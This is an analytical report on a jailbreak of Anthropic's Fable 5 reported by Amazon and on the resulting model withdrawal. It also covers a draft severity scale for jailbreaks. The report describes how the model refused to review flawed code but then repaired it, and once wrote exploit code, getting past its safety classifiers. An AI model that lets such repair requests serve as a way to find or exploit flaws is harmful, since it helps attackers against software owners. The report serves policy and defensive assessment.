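In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The company disagreed that a narrow jailbreak should lead to the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and argued that applying this standard to all developers would essentially halt new releases.

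Anthropic then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. It later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5.

The warning about new releases was only slightly exaggerated. The bug bounty programme 0DIN counted 11 jailbreaks of Fable 5 in June. If each had led to a withdrawal as long as this one, and the withdrawals had not overlapped, the model would have been offline for about 200 days.

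Before the order, Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris of Luta Security to review Amazon's paper, which she describes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code but then repaired it. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass and warned that blocking such requests would make the model less useful for defence.

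Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reviewer, so her assessment was not fully independent. But she has relevant experience, having created the first bug bounties at Microsoft and the Pentagon and served on a Commerce Department advisory committee. She also appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper at the time.

*'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that several other models could review code in the same way. Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the paper when the letter came out. Their support is therefore good evidence of how defenders use such models, but weak evidence of what Amazon had found.

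### What Amazon's test left open

Critics of Anthropic can make a good technical argument without claiming that the jailbreak unlocked everything. As Kahn points out, a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so an attacker could use the same repair request that a defender makes in ordinary work to look for flaws in somebody else's code. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the result as dual-use abilities that the model was not supposed to provide.

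Anthropic calls the jailbreak minor because it stayed within the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. That description fits the repairs better than it fits the code that showed how to exploit a flaw, because Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5 place exploit development in the high-risk group that the classifiers should block. The exploit code gave attackers nothing new, but the classifiers still missed something fairly close to what Anthropic had built them to stop.

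The comparison with weaker models is also limited. It shows that they could match what Fable 5 produced in Amazon's tests, but not how Fable 5 would have handled code with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic wants to block searches for such flaws, but a classifier that checks only a request to repair code cannot determine how obscure the flaw is, because the model has not found it yet. A classifier that checks the answer has a better chance, if it can recognise a rare flaw.

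Researchers could settle this by hiding flaws of increasing difficulty in new code and asking Fable 5 to repair it. They would then compare how many flaws it finds with how many Opus 4.8 and the less restricted Mythos 5 find. If Fable 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, the officials' fear would have been justified, even though Amazon's examples were minor. If it did no better than Opus 4.8, the jailbreak would have given users almost nothing they couldn't already get from that model.

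The repair partly supports Moussouris. Anthropic blocked the technique, but doing so caused more false alarms for programmers, much as she had predicted. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker could try other ways of asking for the same help.

A later test suggests that the jailbreak was not a sign of generally weak safeguards. In the July test that FAR.AI describes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, Fable 5 resisted attacks built from public methods, while attacks built from the same methods succeeded against Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the test used single chat requests that were clearly harmful. It did not cover long coding sessions, in which each request can look legitimate.

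### Any bypass, or only one that adds ability

If any bypass counts as failure, every current model has failed, including the ones that stayed on sale in June. Such a standard cannot help developers decide which weakness to fix first or governments decide which model to worry about. It would also discourage companies from looking for jailbreaks, since each one they reported could get a product withdrawn. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

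Counting only universal jailbreaks as failures is too lenient. A narrow jailbreak might do just one thing, such as find a serious unknown flaw in software that most hospitals use, and one success could be enough for a disaster. Anthropic's statement of 12 June relied heavily on the jailbreak being narrow, but its better argument was that the jailbreak added nothing to what people could already do. When a jailbreak does add something, its breadth is a reason to expect more harm.

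The government had no published criteria for choosing between these standards. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, told CyberScoop that such decisions need "clear rules and consistent standards" (*Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*). R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the directive amounted to the mandatory approval that the president's executive order of 2 June had ruled out. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a proper law. By 18 June, the two sides were working on a shared method for judging the danger of future jailbreaks, according to Politico.

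### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale at the beginning of July, after starting work on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (only informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If "several" means three, for example, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 27 times as serious as one at CJS-1.

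An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level. The last column below estimates how Amazon's jailbreak would do, based on the public descriptions of it:

| Axis | What raises the score | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have | None, according to Anthropic's tests |
| Breadth | It works on more targets, tasks or kinds of attack | Probably high, since many programs need repairs |
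| Ease of weaponization | Turning it into an attack takes less work and less skill with language models | Moderate, because the researchers needed several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | High, because the request is so ordinary |

Capability gain is scored first, and a score of zero ends the assessment. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak is therefore CJS-0, despite its high scores for breadth and discoverability.

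The quality of the output also affects the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs an expert to pick out the real ones. The score falls because the attacker still has to supply much of the skill the model was supposed to replace.

Assessors can raise the provisional level but cannot lower it. They can raise it if the jailbreak has produced something dangerous enough on its own to need a response, such as a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. They can also raise it if several known weaknesses would be worse in combination. Under the draft, a narrow jailbreak can therefore be an emergency, a point the company's argument in June had tended to obscure.

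### How the same jailbreak gains or loses severity

Anthropic's Log4Shell example shows how the axes work together. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of logging software, that let attackers run their own code on a vast number of servers. If a jailbroken model had discovered it in December 2021, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been high. A technique that worked only on this flaw would have scored zero for breadth, but a zero on that axis does not end the assessment. The assessor could also have raised the final level because so many organisations used Log4j.

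Today the same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0. Every scanner detects the flaw, so the assessment ends at the first axis. Log4Shell can still do damage on an outdated server, but an attacker no longer needs a jailbroken model to find it.

Publication, by contrast, raises the rating. A confidential technique that scores zero for discoverability gets the full score on that axis once somebody posts it online. Because the scores are added together, this can move a jailbreak up a level. If Pliny the Liberator's withheld universal jailbreak works, its rating would depend partly on whether he publishes it.

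Under the draft scale, however, publishing a jailbreak does not raise its rating if its capability gain is zero. Moussouris described Amazon's request on her company's website while Fable 5 was offline, but this would not have changed the rating, because Anthropic had found that the technique added nothing to what weaker models offered. A public universal jailbreak with a large capability gain would be the worst combination, since anyone could use it immediately and for many purposes.

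### Problems with the scale

Anthropic has an interest in how people grade jailbreaks. It drafted the scale just after losing its best public model for almost three weeks, and the rule about zero capability gain supports the position it had taken in that dispute. Amazon's involvement offsets this interest a little because Amazon reported the jailbreak, but Amazon is also one of Anthropic's largest investors. All the named partners sell AI models or access to them.

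Who applies the scale may matter more than who wrote it. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and his co-authors complain that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity and decide alone when to update their safeguards (Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*). A common scale would let developers and those who report jailbreaks discuss severity in the same terms, but a developer could still choose a comparison that favors it and score the capability gain as zero. An outside body such as the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could check the score by running the same tasks on other models. It would also need to test harder tasks than those in the original report, as Amazon's case shows.

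A jailbreak's capability gain also falls as other models improve. In June, a jailbreak that unlocked all of Mythos 5's skill at attacking networks would have had a large gain. By December, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in several simulated network attacks, so the same jailbreak would score much lower on those tasks. The lower score is sensible for deciding what to repair first, since a repair prevents little if attackers can download the same help, but it is a misleading measure of danger because networks are no safer than they were in June.

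Estimates of marginal risk have the same problem with moving baselines. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) warns that moving baselines can allow "risk creep", but adds that a fixed baseline can hold back a careful developer while less careful ones go ahead. The Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, left open which baseline to use. Assessors could publish jailbreak scores against both, so that developers could use the moving score to plan repairs and governments could use the fixed score to track total risk.

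The draft covers only hacking, and its scope follows that of Anthropic's hacking classifiers, which leave out most fraud and scams. Its logic would need changes before anyone could apply it to biology. Knowledge of a software flaw is worth much less once defenders patch it, which they can do within days. Dangerous biological knowledge keeps its value for longer because nobody can protect people against a new pathogen as quickly. The draft also gives its highest score for capability gain to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts, but in biology, bringing many novices up to a moderate level might be just as worrying. An assessor can test whether another model finds a software flaw, but cannot safely check whether it helps somebody grow a dangerous virus.

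### Towards a common standard

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, written for security practitioners, supports a scale like the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. It argues that when a type of security problem will never be fully solved, organisations need a standard way to discuss severity to help them decide what to deal with first. The software industry took two decades to learn this, and AI companies are trying to do it in months.

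CVSS scores the lasting features of a flaw separately from those that change, such as whether attackers are already exploiting it. Anthropic's draft combines both in one number, so a reader who sees a jailbreak fall from CJS-3 to CJS-1 can't tell whether the technique has become harder to use or a rival has released a better model.

Anthropic had begun to use the scale's vocabulary by September, when it reported finding no jailbreak of "critical severity" for Fable 5.1. The rating that the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November is modelled on CVSS, according to Ferreira. Its three factors (capability gain, scope and ease of use) closely match three of Anthropic's four axes, but it omits the fourth, discoverability. This would make a jailbreak's rating more stable, because publishing the jailbreak would no longer change it, but less useful for deciding how urgently to respond.

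The Forum's involvement makes competing developers more likely to use the same terms, but it does not make the grading independent, since the Forum represents the companies whose models would be graded. As of early December, no government is known to have adopted either scale or said what rating would justify withdrawing a model.
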